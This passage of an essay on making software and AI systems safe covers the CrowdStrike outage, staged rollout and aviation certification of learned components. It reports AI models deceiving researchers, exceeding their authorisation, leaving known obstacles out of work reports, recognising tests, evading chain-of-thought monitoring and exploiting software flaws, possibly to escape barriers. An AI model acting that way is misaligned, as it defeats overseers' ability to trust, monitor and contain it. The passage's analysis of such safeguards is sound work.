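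Such a barrier is also a program, and the newest models are good at finding bugs in programs. In an OpenAI test described in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine. It ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular found that the model could also discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, though no model broke into a fully protected target. Engineers have long had to contain malware that people write to escape from barriers, and with capable agents they may also have to plan for escape attempts by software they built for ordinary work.

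OpenAI has added a central system called Control Room, which watches what its models are doing and can stop them. Monitors of this sort often read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety documents for GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi writes that OpenAI reported the model was better than its predecessor at evading this monitoring in some tests. Thezvi accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. A spending cap, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the model writes.

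### The CrowdStrike update

A company can also limit the damage by releasing a new version to a few users first, watching for problems, and restoring the old version if it finds any. The security company CrowdStrike skipped this step on 19 July 2024, and its faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world.

CrowdStrike's software runs inside the core of Windows, so if it crashes, the whole computer crashes. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of file had 21 fields, while the code that read it supplied only 20 values. Tests had missed the mismatch because the test files had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never looked up the missing value. The first files sent to customers had the same wildcard.

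The file of 19 July set a specific condition for field 21, so the program tried to read a 21st value, which was beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A separate checking program had approved the file, but it shared the mistaken assumption that there would be 21 values.

The file was available for 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it, and more than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those devices first, about 80,000 would have crashed, and the cause would have been obvious within minutes. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) said it released full versions of its software in stages, beginning with its own staff. It didn't do this for the small files, which it classed as configuration data, not code.

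Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others couldn't start properly and needed repair by hand. Ten days later, about 99% were back online. CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the program check the length of the list before reading it. It also began testing every field without a wildcard and releasing these files in stages, with a wait between stages.

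Staged release suits a fault like this one, which appeared quickly and was impossible to miss. Many failures of learned systems are rarer and harder to notice. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a case, and someone would still have to notice it. The people in a trial may also differ from later users, particularly if the company picks trusted organisations and the danger comes from attackers. The flattering version of GPT-4o got through a small trial.

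A company can restore a model's old weights only where it runs the model on its own servers. If it has published the new weights for anyone to download, it can't take them back.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely. The Hugging Face break-in had prompted the company to build a test of whether a model would exceed its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

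Later that month OpenAI abandoned the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports a milder account from Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI. She said the model was less inclined to avoid work than before, but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. The previous version's perfect score evidently did not guarantee that the next one would behave well.

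OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 after it did poorly in the company's own tests, so the check before release worked. About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its safety report, as quoted by thezvi, the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting had been one of the reasons for dropping GPT-6.1. The new model may still be a great improvement on GPT-6.1, because the report compares it with GPT-6. Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating the omissions.

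GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so its good test results are weaker grounds for releasing it. CrowdStrike's faulty file, by contrast, would have crashed any test computer that used the last field.

### Why aviation certifies the process

Regulators face the same uncertainty when they decide whether an aircraft may fly. Nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so under DO-178C developers instead provide evidence of how they worked. The standard sorts software into five levels by the harm its failure could do. Software at the highest level must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check many of them.

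Much of the evidence consists of records that link requirements to code and tests. If the cinema's ticket software came under DO-178C, "customers aged 65 and over pay 8 pounds" would be a numbered requirement, linked to the line of code that implements it and the test that checks it. The developers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure coverage by recording which code those tests run. A line that no test reaches may do something that no requirement calls for, or may show that a requirement is missing.

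This process works well for finding code that departs from its requirements, but a team can follow it carefully and still implement a bad requirement. Boeing's specification for the 737 MAX allowed software to push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. The software did so in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The process also doesn't estimate the chance of failure. Confidence in it rests largely on the good record of earlier aircraft, and learned systems have no comparable record in flight controls.

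### Standards for learned components

Developers can't trace a requirement to a particular weight in a neural network, and a single input can run every line of the code around it. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that regulators must therefore assess the training data and how developers validated the model, as well as the software. Developers must also identify the conditions in which the model becomes unreliable.

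The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*. Developers first define the conditions in which the system will operate, then show that their data covers them. For a camera that recognises runways, they might divide distance, angle, brightness and visibility into ten bands each, giving 10,000 combinations. They would need enough pictures for the combinations that can occur, in realistic proportions. They then test the trained network on separate data and check that small disturbances don't change its output much. Finally, they confirm that the version installed in the aircraft gives the same results as the one they trained, which they can do using the ordinary software process.

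Coverage of conditions thus serves part of the purpose of code coverage, and it has a similar limit, because testers can't use a table of conditions to find a condition that nobody listed. It also relies on the network treating all pictures within one combination of conditions alike, and adversarial examples show that networks don't always do this. EASA commissioned a two-year project from Airbus Protect and two partners to find concrete ways to meet the agency's aims, and has published the final report.

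The industry's own standard has taken longer. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee explains why existing standards can't be relied on for AI. The new standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Committee slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the document as a draft, gave the end of 2026.

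EASA's own rule is also unfinished. The agency proposed it in November 2025 and accepted comments until March 2026, but as of September it had not responded to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but as a publicly available specification (PAS), it must eventually be replaced with a fuller document or withdrawn. ISO 26262 recommends measuring code coverage, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 calls for manufacturers to set safety requirements for the AI component and its data, and to argue from test results and other evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also calls for them to keep monitoring the component once the cars are on the road, since drivers will meet conditions that the data didn't include.
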